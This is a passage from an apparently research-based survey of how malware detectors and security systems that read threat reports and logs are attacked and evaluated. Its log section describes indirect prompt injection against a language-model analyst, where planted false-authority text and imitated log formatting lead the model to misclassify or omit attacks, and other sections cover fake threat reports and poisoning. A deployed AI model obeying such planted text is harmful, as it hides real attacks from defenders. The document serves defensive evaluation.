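Herzog and colleagues ran their five attacks partly to test MalSets, an Android detector they designed to withstand any number of additions to an app. DREBIN's features are strings, such as the names of requested permissions. It adds up their weights, so enough harmless strings can outweigh the malicious ones. DeepDrebin has the same weakness because its first layer also adds up the strings' contributions. Both DREBIN and DeepDrebin usually keep about 10,000 strings chosen during training and ignore all others, even though most of the distinct strings in later apps are new.

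MalSets converts every string into numbers with a general text encoder, so it can use strings that first appear after training. A small network φ then turns each string s into 200 values. For each position j, the detector keeps only the largest value among all the strings S in the app:

r_j(S) = max φ_j(s), over all s in S.

The malware score is

f(S) = b + Σ w_j r_j(S), where no weight w_j is negative.

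If the strings in an app have the values 5, 1 and 0 at some position, the largest is 5, and a thousand added strings with smaller values leave it at 5. An added string with a larger value raises it. Since no weight is negative, the score cannot fall, and for any set of added strings o,

f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S).

A detector with this property is called monotone. The guarantee depends on using both the largest values and restricted weights. With the largest values alone, the full-knowledge attack still got 96.5% of detected malware past the detector, because additions could raise positions that counted as evidence of a harmless app. Restricting only the last layer of DeepDrebin did not help.

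The drawback of this design is that nothing an app contains can lower its score. If a harmless app contains every string found in a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report this problem for 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 strings and for 3% when it uses all strings, which is one reason to use them all.

They tested the detectors on a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. Each detector trained on apps from 2021 and received 400 new labels a month from January 2022. The scores cover July 2022 to December 2024, in three settings:

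1. No attacker is present.
2. Each month, an attacker alters the malware that the current detector catches, but the altered apps never enter retraining.
3. From January 2022, the full-knowledge attacker alters every malicious app, and the altered apps replace the originals in the pool from which analysts label.

The third setting has two versions. In version A, the attacker stops once the detector classifies the app as benign. In version B, the attacker continues until the detector's confidence in that classification seems high enough that analysts are unlikely to label the app. The table compares MalSets with an otherwise similar detector that lacks the weight restriction, with DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning, and with MonoGBT, a version of LightGBM in which no feature can lower the score. "Evaded" is the share of malware that the detector catches unaltered but misses after the full-knowledge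 attack.

| Detector | F1, no attacker | Evaded, monthly attacks | F1 / evaded, attacked retraining A | F1 / evaded, attacked retraining B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.305 | 100.0% | 0.000 / 100.0% | 0.000 / 100.0% |
| LightGBM | 0.381 | 100.0% | 0.091 / 80.7% | 0.054 / 82.9% |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 100.0% | 0.323 / 26.0% | 0.341 / 20.7% |
| MalSets, unrestricted weights | 0.481 | 96.5% | 0.367 / 24.5% | 0.303 / 24.5% |
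| MonoGBT | 0.239 | 0.0% | 0.239 / 0.0% | 0.239 / 0.0% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.0% | 0.384 / 0.0% | 0.384 / 0.0% |

The restriction lowers MalSets's F1 by about a fifth when nobody attacks. Earlier monotone designs lose more. MonoGBT's F1 is 37% lower than LightGBM's, and DeepDrebin's falls by 65% when all its weights have to be non-negative. The zeros in the table follow from the proof, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the formula correctly.

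A detector that nobody evades can still miss a lot of malware, because malware it would have missed anyway doesn't count as evaded. MalSets has an F1 of 0.384, so its precision and detection rate can't both be above 38.4%. A security team would need better results than that from the system as a whole.

Retraining changes the comparison considerably. Under monthly attacks that never reach the training data, the unrestricted detector's F1 drops to 0.023, so MalSets is far better. Once analysts label some of the attacked apps, the unrestricted detector recovers to 0.367, close enough to MalSets's 0.384 that differences between training runs could account for the gap. MalSets has a clearer advantage when the attacker also avoids labelling. However, DRMD did slightly better against that attacker than against the simpler one, so avoiding the analysts doesn't always help the attacker. A team that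 sees few deliberate attacks could reasonably prefer the unrestricted detector for its higher score on unattacked apps.

The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who hides a suspicious web address removes a string, which may lower the score. Herzog and colleagues leave removal and disguise out of their threat model. An attacker could also poison the detector by adding malicious-looking strings to harmless apps and waiting for it to retrain on them. The third setting doesn't test poisoning, because it includes altered malware but no harmless apps altered in this way.

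### Should the defence adapt during the test?

Monthly retraining lets a defender respond, but slowly. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues propose that tests should also let the defence respond during an attack. They distinguish attacks that a person configures for a particular defence from self-adaptive attacks, which adjust their own settings based on the target's outputs. They argue that defences should also be able to adapt themselves, and that evaluators should measure each side against the best opponent they can train.

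The experiments used image classifiers. The defence stores recent queries, because an attacker who makes small changes to one picture sends many similar queries. If a new query is close enough to the last one flagged as hostile, the system returns the second most likely class. The simple version uses a fixed distance limit, while the adaptive version learns when to change it. Attackers can learn their step sizes and, against the harder defences, can also transform the pictures to make successive queries look less alike.

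The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with up to 5,000 queries per attack.

| Attack | Defence | Guessing Smart | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 5% | 100% |
| Self-adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Default | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Self-adaptive | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Default | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Self-adaptive | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
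| Both learn at once, best case for attacker | | 5% | 23% |
| Both learn at once, best case for defender | | 0% | 1% |

The fixed defence looked almost perfect against default attacks, but self-adaptive attacks defeated it most of the time. Adapting the attacks raised their success rates against Blacklight, a published defence that also looks for similar queries, from 15% to 78% for HopSkipJump and from 0% to 98% for Guessing Smart. The adaptive defence was much harder to defeat and barely affected ordinary users. The classifier's accuracy on their pictures stayed above 91%, compared with 91.7% without a defence.

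The last two rows come from the same set-up, so the gap between 23% and 1% for HopSkipJump reflects chance variation in training. When both sides learn at once, neither is guaranteed to reach its best strategy, so a low success rate could mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker learned badly. Evaluators need to report several training runs to give readers some idea of which. Each rate also comes from only 100 test attacks, so a difference of one or two points means little.

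Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest extending the method to malware and network intrusion, where nobody has shown that it would perform as well. The defence also depends on seeing the attacker's queries, so it would suit a scanner that runs only on the vendor's servers. If an attacker extracts the model from a product on their own computer, as in the third and fourth threat models for OBELISK, they can practise against the copy without the defender seeing any queries.

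## How are systems that read threat intelligence and logs tested?

An attacker can mislead a cognitive security system without changing the malicious program. They can publish a false report about the program, or send a server a request containing text meant for the system that later reads the server's log. A false report is a form of poisoning and can affect many later conclusions, while text planted in a log is closer to evasion because it usually affects only the verdict on that event.

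### One false report, from text to answer

Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, traced a false report through such a system. Some of them had also worked on the Maryland assistant that detected the imitation of WannaCry. The team further trained GPT-2, a small public language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Given the first sentence of a genuine text, the model generated a fake continuation. One continuation wrongly placed a Chinese state-sponsored group in Moscow.

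Another false text concerned the SolarWinds hack, a months-long breach at a company that makes network-monitoring software. Security experts had seized a web domain used in the attack and turned it into a "killswitch" against the attackers. In the false version, the killswitch became a service that a malicious user connected to by clicking an icon. This claim went through the following steps:

1. **Publication.** A real attacker would post the text on a blog or forum from which the system collects reports. The researchers skipped this step and kept the text on their own machines.
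2. **Extraction.** A trained program labelled "SolarWinds hack" as a campaign, and "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack patterns. A neural network then linked the campaign to both patterns with the relation "uses".
3. **Storage.** The system added these two false facts to a knowledge graph that already held facts from genuine reports on SolarWinds.
4. **Answer.** A query for campaigns that use "clicks an icon" returned the SolarWinds hack. A query for the attack patterns used in SolarWinds returned four answers, two of them false.

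The first query is a weak test because it contains the exact phrase that the false report had introduced. The second is more worrying, since anyone researching SolarWinds might run it, and nothing marked the false answers. But Ranade and colleagues give only this one worked example. They didn't measure how many false reports would get into the graph or how often those reports would change an answer, and they didn't connect the graph to a detector to see whether the detector would miss an attack. The false facts were also accidents of text generation, whereas a real attacker would choose facts that helped the attack.

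The group also tested whether people could spot the false texts. Ten security professionals, averaging 15 years of experience, each rated 28 genuine and 28 generated texts without looking anything up. Their 560 ratings covered 112 texts.

| | Rated true | Rated fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine text | 206 | 74 |
| Generated text | 220 | 60 |

The professionals were right 266 times, or 47.5% of the time, which is about as good as guessing. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its counts.) They accepted most texts of both kinds, 74% of the genuine ones and 79% of the generated ones. In practice, an analyst could check a claim against other sources, and false reports would probably make up far less than half of the texts. The generated texts that the professionals caught tended to contain more language errors, and newer language models make fewer of those.

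### Relevance is not truth

Many systems first use a classifier to discard texts unrelated to security. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) tested whether an attacker could get irrelevant text past this filter. They used ChatGPT-4o to rewrite 11,074 security-related tweets so that each kept the look and some key words of a security warning but was about something else. In one example, a software upgrade notice contains a number resembling the identifier of a known flaw. Three security professionals discarded 1,340 rewritten texts that didn't resemble security warnings, which left 9,734.

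A neural network trained to pick out security-related tweets accepted 9,402 of these texts, or 97%. ChatGPT-4o accepted 75%, even though it had written such texts itself. The researchers repeated the test with extracts from longer threat reports.

| Classifier | First version of the tweets | Refined version | Extracts from threat reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | 87% | 97% | 97% |
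| ChatGPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% |

These false-positive rates cover only texts written to deceive a classifier, so they don't mean that 97% of ordinary tweets would be wrongly accepted. Shafee and colleagues refined their instructions for writing the texts until the specialised network accepted more than 80% of the resulting texts. The two ChatGPT models may have done better partly because nobody had tuned the texts against them.

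An error in this test means labelling a text as security-related when it isn't. A false claim that criminals are exploiting a real flaw is still security-related, so a classifier that accepts it has made no error. A system could therefore score perfectly and still accept the kind of false report that Ranade and colleagues studied.

The same problem affects the group's flooding test, in which an attacker tries to overwhelm analysts with repetitive warnings. The specialised network accepted 88% of 110,740 paraphrases of genuine security tweets. Accepting them was correct, so a more accurate classifier would have accepted even more. The researchers didn't measure how much time analysts would lose or which real warnings they would miss.

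Shafee and colleagues also simulated poisoning by adding the 9,402 accepted texts to the network's training data, labelled as security-related, over seven rounds. The network's F1 was 0.93 after the first 500 texts, 0.90 after 4,500 and 0.57 after all of them. By the end, nearly half of the training texts labelled as security-related were fakes. The simulation assumes that analysts would approve every fake for retraining. The professionals who reviewed the texts knew they were fake and judged only whether they resembled security warnings, so their approval doesn't show that an unsuspecting analyst would believe the texts.

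### Trusting the source

One defence is provenance tracking, which records where each fact came from. In *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs*, Mitra, Piplai and colleagues (2021) gave every report its own identifier and linked each extracted fact to it. The identifier leads to the report's web address, and from there to its publisher, author, date, type and the pages it drew on. An analyst can then see where an answer came from, or limit a query to certain kinds of sources. For example, if a stranger on Twitter and Adobe disagree about how to fix a flaw in an Adobe product, Adobe's bulletin should carry more weight.

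The system also calculates a score for each source. Mitra and colleagues set part of this score in advance, at 0.7 for an after-action report (a detailed analysis of an incident, usually from an established organisation) and 0.3 for a blog post. They demonstrated the system on two reports by the security company Lookout, and a query for malware named in after-action reports correctly returned both programs. This shows that the graph can store where information came from, but they included no false reports, so they did not test whether storing origins keeps false information out.

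Provenance tracking fails if the attacker takes over a trusted source. Suppose someone breaks into a security company's website and publishes a false after-action report. The system will correctly record the company as the publisher and give the report a weight of 0.7 based on its type. An independent researcher's blog post that exposes the falsehood gets 0.3, so the defence favours the false report by working as designed. Once someone discovers the break-in, the system's owners can still use the provenance links to find and delete every fact that came from the false report. The links can also reveal that ten apparently separate blog posts all drew on one source, provided the bloggers cited it.

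Some researchers check a report's content instead. *KGV* (2024) treats assessing the credibility of threat reports as a form of fact-checking, and Shafee and colleagues suggest comparing claims with databases of known flaws and attack methods. Such a check could catch a false report from a trusted source, but it could also reject a true warning about a new attack because the databases don't list it yet. Shafee and colleagues cite a finding that relevant tweets can appear up to 148 days before the US national database lists a flaw. A system that rejects everything unconfirmed would lose these early warnings, which are a major reason for reading informal sources.

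### Hostile text in an organisation's own logs

An organisation usually trusts its own logs, but they contain text chosen by outsiders, such as attempted usernames and requested web addresses. An attacker can use those fields to give instructions or false explanations to a language model that reads the logs. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to collect the text because the server records it automatically.

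Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o mini as a security analyst reading artificial log entries. They assumed an attacker who has no access to the network and knows that a language model will read the logs, but doesn't know the model's instructions. They planted four kinds of text in malicious entries, with 120 malicious entries in each test condition. False claims of authority and imitations of the log system's formatting often worked, while plain orders to ignore earlier instructions and text disguised as encoded data almost never did. The table gives the success rate of each kind with no defence and with the defence that had the lowest average success rate. That defence marks log fields as untrusted and restricts the model's output to fixed options.

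| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, defended | Imitated formatting, no defence | Imitated formatting, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an entry | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise an incident | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

With this defence, the average success rate across all tasks and all four kinds of text fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average understates the risk, because half of the attacks hardly ever worked and an attacker would choose one that did. For each task, the more successful kind of text still worked between 20% and 38% of the time against the defended model.

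The worst result came from imitated formatting, which corrupted 96% of the undefended summaries. None of the corrupted summaries explicitly described the attack as harmless. They omitted it or played it down, so testing classification alone, or looking only for a "benign" label, would have missed the corruption.

GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may do better or worse. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulation of a language-model analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that plain orders would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but they never fooled the real model. Success rates from older studies are therefore a poor substitute for testing the model that an organisation will use. Older results are also a poor guide to how well defences will work on that model. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) reports that, in tests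 of general language models, instructions to verify information made some models more likely to accept planted false claims.

### What happens to the attack in the end?

Pandey and Bhujang scored single outputs from one model. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, followed attacks through an entire system, from the first log entries to the alerts that human analysts receive. The test used a simulated organisation with 200 employees, 35 log sources and about 415,000 recorded events a day. It included 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity, such as nightly backups, that sometimes resembles them. Canale measured the share of attacks the system found while raising at most ten false alarms a day.

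A language model that reviewed the alerts removed 90% of the false ones. It also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks it saw, and more when attackers wrote innocent explanations for their activity into fields they controlled. Suppose ten of 100 alerts are real attacks, and the model removes 81 false alerts and four real ones. That leaves analysts with nine false alerts and six real ones, so precision rises from 10% to 40%. An evaluator who looked only at precision would see a large improvement and miss that the model had dismissed four of the ten attacks.

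Canale therefore limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if its confidence was at least 90%. With Gemini 4 as the model, the complete system detected 61% of attacks in three simulated periods, with 5.8 false alarms a day. About 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and none of seven when an attacker adapted the cover stories to the system.

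Seven attacks are too few to show that the model rarely dismisses real ones. If its true dismissal rate were 35%, it would still dismiss none of seven independent attacks about 5% of the time. In three new simulated periods, with no change to the system, the model dismissed four attacks. The system also detected only 17% of attacks of types not used to tune it. Many of these misses could come from the detectors that raise the alerts, not from the language model. The simulation had unusually complete logs, which should make detection easier. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the systems Canale tested found the activity of a team playing the attacker only once within the limit on false alarms.

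### What to withhold

Tests of systems that read threat intelligence and logs should withhold whole groups of texts that share a source, style, incident or purpose. If a test withholds only individual texts, those texts can still share these features with the ones used in development.

Withholding whole sources from training shows whether the system evaluates claims or has only learned which websites to believe. Some false reports in the test should come from sources the system already trusts, to simulate a break-in at one of them. The evaluator can add these reports to a private copy of the data without publishing them.

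**Writing styles** matter because Shafee and colleagues produced their main set of fakes with one model and one set of instructions. A filter trained on some of those fakes might catch the rest by recognising ChatGPT's style. The test should include false texts by people and by language models that the designer didn't use. It should also include true reports written by language models, since many honest companies use such models and a filter that rejects all machine-written text would discard their reports too.

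All texts about one incident should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, like near copies of one malware sample. Withholding a whole incident type from training, such as theft by employees, is a harder test. Canale withheld ten of the 26 attack types, which revealed that reinforcement learning made a small model worse at handling unfamiliar attacks. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about real attacks of the withheld types. Afterward, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs.

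Finally, a test can vary the attacker's **goal**. In their test, Pandey and Bhujang planted only text meant to make an attack look harmless. An attacker might instead want to make a harmless program look malicious, blame the wrong group or waste the analysts' time. A defence tuned to discount claims that something is safe might not catch a false accusation.

### Scoring decisions and false alarms

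The simplest way to measure the effect of planted text is to run the same incidents twice, with and without it. The evaluator then counts how many final decisions change, checking whether an attack still reaches an analyst, whether the summary mentions it and whether the recommended response would contain it. Without the run that leaves out the planted text, the evaluator can't tell a successful deception from a mistake the system would have made anyway.

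The harmless incidents need the same treatment, because false reports can also cause damage by raising alarms. Suppose a false report describes the normal behaviour of a popular update program as a sign of ransomware. If the system accepts the report, a test of text classification will count one error. In an organisation with 5,000 computers, that error could raise 5,000 alarms, and if the system automatically isolates machines it flags as infected, it could shut down the whole office. By contrast, thousands of irrelevant tweets might pass the first filter without changing any decision. The evaluator should therefore report false alarms per day, the hours analysts spend on them, and any harmless machines or accounts that the system blocks.

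## What should a held-out adversarial evaluation look like?

A held-out adversarial evaluation tests a detector against attacks and attackers that played no part in building or tuning it. Few studies take all the precautions this requires. TESSERACT, for example, orders apps by date but includes no attacker. Zaro withheld whole attack families from training, but one person built both the detectors and the attacks on them.

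### The steps, in order

1. State the claim and the threat model so precisely that a result could contradict them. No test could refute "protects against zero-day malware". A test could refute "catches at least 70% of malware from families absent from training, over nine months without retraining, while flagging at most 1% of harmless files".
2. Clean the data. The evaluator groups near copies, checks labels and looks for shortcuts, following rules written before anyone trains a detector.
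3. Split the data by time and source. Every training item should be older than every test item, and some test items should come from organisations that supplied no training data.
4. Withhold whole attack families from everything the designer uses. Besides the training data, this includes signatures, threat reports and the data for choosing features.
5. Freeze the detector, including its threshold, its preprocessing and any prompts. The evaluator can record a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them.
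6. Let a separate team attack the frozen detector, with the knowledge and access that the threat model allows. The team develops its methods on older malware and checks that its attacks are not simply weak.
7. Open the sealed data, let the team apply its methods to the malicious items, and score the detector once.
8. Publish the results, including the attacks that succeeded and any claim that failed.

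If the designer repairs the detector after seeing the attacks, the repaired version is a new detector and needs a new test.

A separate team is worth the effort because designers can badly underestimate attacks on their own work. Biggio gives an example in a 2025 talk, *Wild Patterns: Twenty Years of Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning Security*. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion they could think of. It worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed the detector's robustness to its nonlinear model. The same year, Biggio and others published a gradient-based attack on such models. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

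### Twenty-four months of malware

Suppose a company wants to test a detector for Windows malware, using programs collected from ten client organisations. (All the dates and numbers in this example are invented.)

| Months | Dates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | January–December 2024 | Train the model |
| 13–15 | January–March 2025 | Choose settings and set the threshold |
| 16–24 | April–December 2025 | Sealed test |

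Before training starts, the evaluator lists six malware families and removes all their samples from months 1–15. The designer receives the remaining data but not the list. Two of the ten organisations contribute data only to the sealed months, so the evaluator can compare the detector's scores at familiar and unfamiliar organisations.

The designer freezes the detector on 31 March 2025, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless files from months 13–15. The sealed months are still in the future, so nobody can have tuned the detector to them. A company that needs results sooner could run the same design on old data, but its designer might already have read about the attacks of 2025.

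The evaluator opens the sealed data on 1 April 2026. The three-month wait gives antivirus products time to correct their verdicts on the last files to arrive. Joyce and colleagues built a similar delay into EMBER2024 by looking up each file's verdicts again at least 90 days after it first appeared. Meanwhile, the attackers can practise on malware from months 13–15.

Families that first appear after March 2025 are also unseen, but the evaluator should report them separately from the six on the list. The designer may have heard of the six and chosen features with them in mind, which isn't possible for a family that didn't exist yet.

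If the company retrains its product every month, the test should retrain it on the same schedule and remove the six families from the training data each time. Otherwise, one month of new labels could turn an unseen family into a known one.

### Four scores and their average

The sealed malware falls into four groups, depending on whether its family appeared in training and whether the attackers altered it. An altered sample counts as caught only if the detector flags every working version the attackers made within their limits. The table gives invented results for two detectors.

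| Cell | Items | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known family, unaltered | 8,000 | 97% | 93% |
| Known family, altered | 1,000 | 80% | 86% |
| Unseen family, unaltered | 800 | 50% | 72% |
| Unseen family, altered | 200 | 15% | 57% |
| All | 10,000 | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Detector A is better at catching ordinary malware from known families, but B catches almost four times as many altered attacks from unseen families. The averages in the last row make the detectors look equally good because known, unaltered malware makes up 80% of the test. If each cell had equal weight, A would average 60.5% and B 77%. Neither set of weights is right for every buyer, so the report should give all four scores.

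Even a single cell can hide a lot. Detector A's 50% on unaltered malware from unseen families might break down like this:

| Withheld family | Items | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Q | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| R | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| S | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| T | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| U | 10 | 2 | 20% |

A caught 50% of the items, but its average catch rate across families is 34% because it did best on the largest family. If the evaluator had left P off the list, A would have caught 23% of the remaining items.

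"Unaltered" here means only that nobody altered the item to escape this detector. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evasion by Android malware, notes that malware authors constantly adapt to avoid detection. Some "unaltered" items will therefore contain tricks aimed at other products, and a few of those tricks may also work on this detector.

### What to report

The main score should use the frozen threshold and be reported with the detector's actual false-positive rate in the sealed months. That rate may not be 1%, since harmless items also change, as Zaro's test on later traffic showed. To compare two detectors, the evaluator can also calculate what each would have caught with its threshold set to give exactly 1% false positives on the sealed harmless files, but nobody could have set those thresholds in advance.

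The evaluation report should include how many queries the attack team made, what each query returned, how many hours the team worked and what expertise it had. It should separate the effort of finding the first evasion from the effort of repeating it, rather than give a single average, because a team may spend weeks finding a method and then evade the detector with one query per file. It should also include how many altered programs stopped working, since those don't count as evasions.

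Evaluators should publish results for each family and, if they trained the detector several times, for each random seed. They should also list what they left out. Zaro, for example, reports excluding two attack classes that had only 36 and 11 flows.

Finally, the report should include the detector's performance without any attack. A detector that flags everything can't be evaded, and less extreme detectors can also gain resistance by raising more false alarms or missing more ordinary malware.

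### Sixty failed attempts

Suppose the attackers make 60 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, then the probability of 60 failures is

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If p were higher, 60 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound on p. For n attempts without a success, 3/n approximates this bound well unless n is small.

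The bound covers only attempts drawn in the same way as the 60. If the team attacked randomly chosen spyware with one tool, the bound doesn't apply to ransomware, a better tool, or an attacker who picks the easiest file to disguise.

A bigger problem is that the attempts may not be independent. Suppose three teams make 20 attempts each, and each team uses one method that works on either every file or none. The evaluator then has three independent trials, not 60. If all three methods fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that a method succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

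Even at a true success rate of 4.9%, an attacker who made another 60 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough.

### Six families

The same problem affects tests on withheld families, because items from one family tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent items as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of items, m is the number in each family, and ρ measures how alike the verdicts within a family are, from 0 (no more alike than verdicts on unrelated items) to 1 (always identical). With 6,000 items from six equal families and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 12. If ρ is 1, it is 6. Adding another thousand samples to each family would barely change either figure.

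In Zaro's results, the random forest's detection rates for the six withheld families averaged 76.2%. If all 14,642 test flows in a run were independent, the 95% margin of error for their pooled detection rate would be less than one percentage point. Treating the six family averages as the sample instead gives a margin of 25 points around the 76.2% average. This calculation is crude with only six families, and its interval extends past the maximum possible rate of 100%. Zaro's own confidence intervals come from the five seeds, so they measure variation between training runs but not between families.

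With the same spread between families, an evaluator would need about 25 families to bring the margin down to 10 points. If six families are withheld and a detector catches most of each one, the formula for failed attacks gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of new families it would mostly miss.

Both calculations also assume that the withheld families are a random sample of the new families the detector will face. Evaluators usually choose from the families that have names and enough samples, so the real uncertainty is larger than any such interval.

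### Opening the seal more than once

A sealed test set becomes less useful each time a designer learns a result from it. Suppose a designer has 20 versions of a detector that would each catch 50% of unseen malware in the long run. If the evaluator tests them all on 100 independent malware samples, their scores will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of about five points. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, if the versions' errors are unrelated. The designer will probably publish that version, even though it is no better than the others.

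The evaluator can slow the leak of information about the held-out data by limiting the number of scorings and publishing a log of every one, including those of versions the designer abandoned. Telling the designer only whether a version passed reveals less than reporting a score for each family. The evaluator can publish the full results when retiring the data.

In the example above, the evaluator could also open the sealed months in three blocks: April to June, July to September, and October to December. This gives three separate tests, each with less data. The last block is also further from the training period, so a lower score there may only reflect the detector's age. The evaluator would have to divide the six withheld families too, leaving two for each test. The only lasting remedy is to collect data from new months and new families.

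Products that learn from their customers' files can also learn from test files, even if no one intends it, so the test set is no longer held out. In *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time*, Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on antivirus products at five intervals, using harmless apps with malicious payloads hidden inside. The products soon adapted to the hiding techniques, but often with inadequate signatures, and some flagged the original harmless app. An evaluator who saw only the rising detection rate could have mistaken this for better detection. When reusing old samples, it therefore makes sense to test the harmless originals as well.

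### A contest between defenders and attackers

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition is the well-known precedent closest to this protocol's attack step. In 2019, contestants had full access to three malware detectors, and several contestants evaded all three completely. Microsoft's *machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack* (2020) describes the next year's rules, which separated defence from attack. Defenders could submit working detectors from 15 June to 23 July, and these had to catch real malware at a moderate false-positive rate. From 6 August to 18 September, attackers could send files to the hosted detectors and receive yes-or-no answers. A sandbox ran the final files to check that they still worked.

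CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* is the organiser's account of the contest. About 60 people registered, but only two submitted valid detectors. Attackers faced these two and a public LightGBM model. Five contestants got working malware past at least one of the three, and the detectors scanned files 5,654 times in total.

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning defence, built by a group in Braunschweig. It combined several kinds of model with a stateful defence, which takes earlier queries into account, and it resisted a variety of attacks from independent attackers. But Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, who won the attack contest, reached the maximum score by getting past all three detectors. A ranking of the defences alone would not have shown that the best one could still be beaten.

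The organisers froze the detectors after they were built and before the attacks began, but they departed from the protocol in other ways. They chose only malware that all three detectors already caught, so the results measure how often attackers could make detected malware evade detection, and exclude malware that the detectors would have missed without modification. Ceschin and Botacin had also submitted the second-placed detector, so one of the three detectors they attacked was their own.

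The scoring rules also made the attackers noticeably more cautious about submitting files, because ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries. This rule rewarded efficiency but may have discouraged exploration, so the results could understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

CUJO AI's organiser also made a serious mistake that put the wrong person first. For the last five days of the contest, the system accepted every altered file as working, even if it crashed. The organiser noticed only after the apparent winner had sent in a description of his method, and was able to correct the ranking by rechecking the files, which still existed. An evaluator should plan for such mistakes by keeping every submitted file and having someone other than the attackers and the platform's author check a sample.

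The 2021 edition added the phishing contest that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues analysed. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that year's results.

### Three tracks for Android malware

ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* announced a contest with results in April 2025. ELLIS is a European network of AI researchers, and ELSA is an EU project on secure and safe AI. The contest's three tracks covered attacks in feature space, attacks on real apps, and change over time.

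In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the competition's design and their winning entry in the first track. Detectors were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, 10% of which were malicious. For the two attack tracks, the test data were 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and a detector qualified only if it flagged at most 1% of the harmless ones. In the first track, the attacker knew the features, saw the detector's scores, had unlimited queries and could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features. In the second, the attacker modified real apps without knowing the model or its features. The third track scored detectors by the area under time (AUT) of their F1 score over four test periods.

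| Detector | Harmless apps flagged, of 5,000 | Detected, no attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Real apps altered | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 18 | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.79 |
| SecSVM | 22 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.77 |
| C-PCT | 20 | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.62 |
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.78 |

SecSVM is a hardened version of DREBIN with more evenly spread weights, and C-PCT is a neural network trained on successive periods. C-PCT had the highest score among the official entrants in the second track, which did not include DeepTrust. A different detector led each track. DREBIN held up best over time but failed against an attacker who changed 100 features, so the organisers were right not to combine the tracks into one score.

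Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues correctly describe DeepTrust's 19.9% as an improvement of 266% over SecSVM, but the attacker still got four-fifths of the malware past DeepTrust, the winning detector. DeepTrust also raised more than twice as many false alarms as SecSVM. Both were under the false-positive limit, but comparing them at the same false-positive rate would be fairer. DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms among 5,000 apps, so its true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 1.3%, and it qualified partly by luck.

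The competition departed furthest from the protocol by letting entrants run the test themselves. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, told participants to download the datasets, run the provided code and submit the results. An entrant could therefore have scored many versions and submitted the best. Nothing suggests that the winners did this, but when they later studied DeepTrust's components, they scored a long series of variants on the Track 1 test data, which shows how easy it would have been.

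The winners also knew what kind of attack to expect. They tuned DeepTrust's networks on validation data for detection after 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same limits the competition used for scoring. The rules allowed this, but the 19.9% comes from an attack the designers had prepared for.

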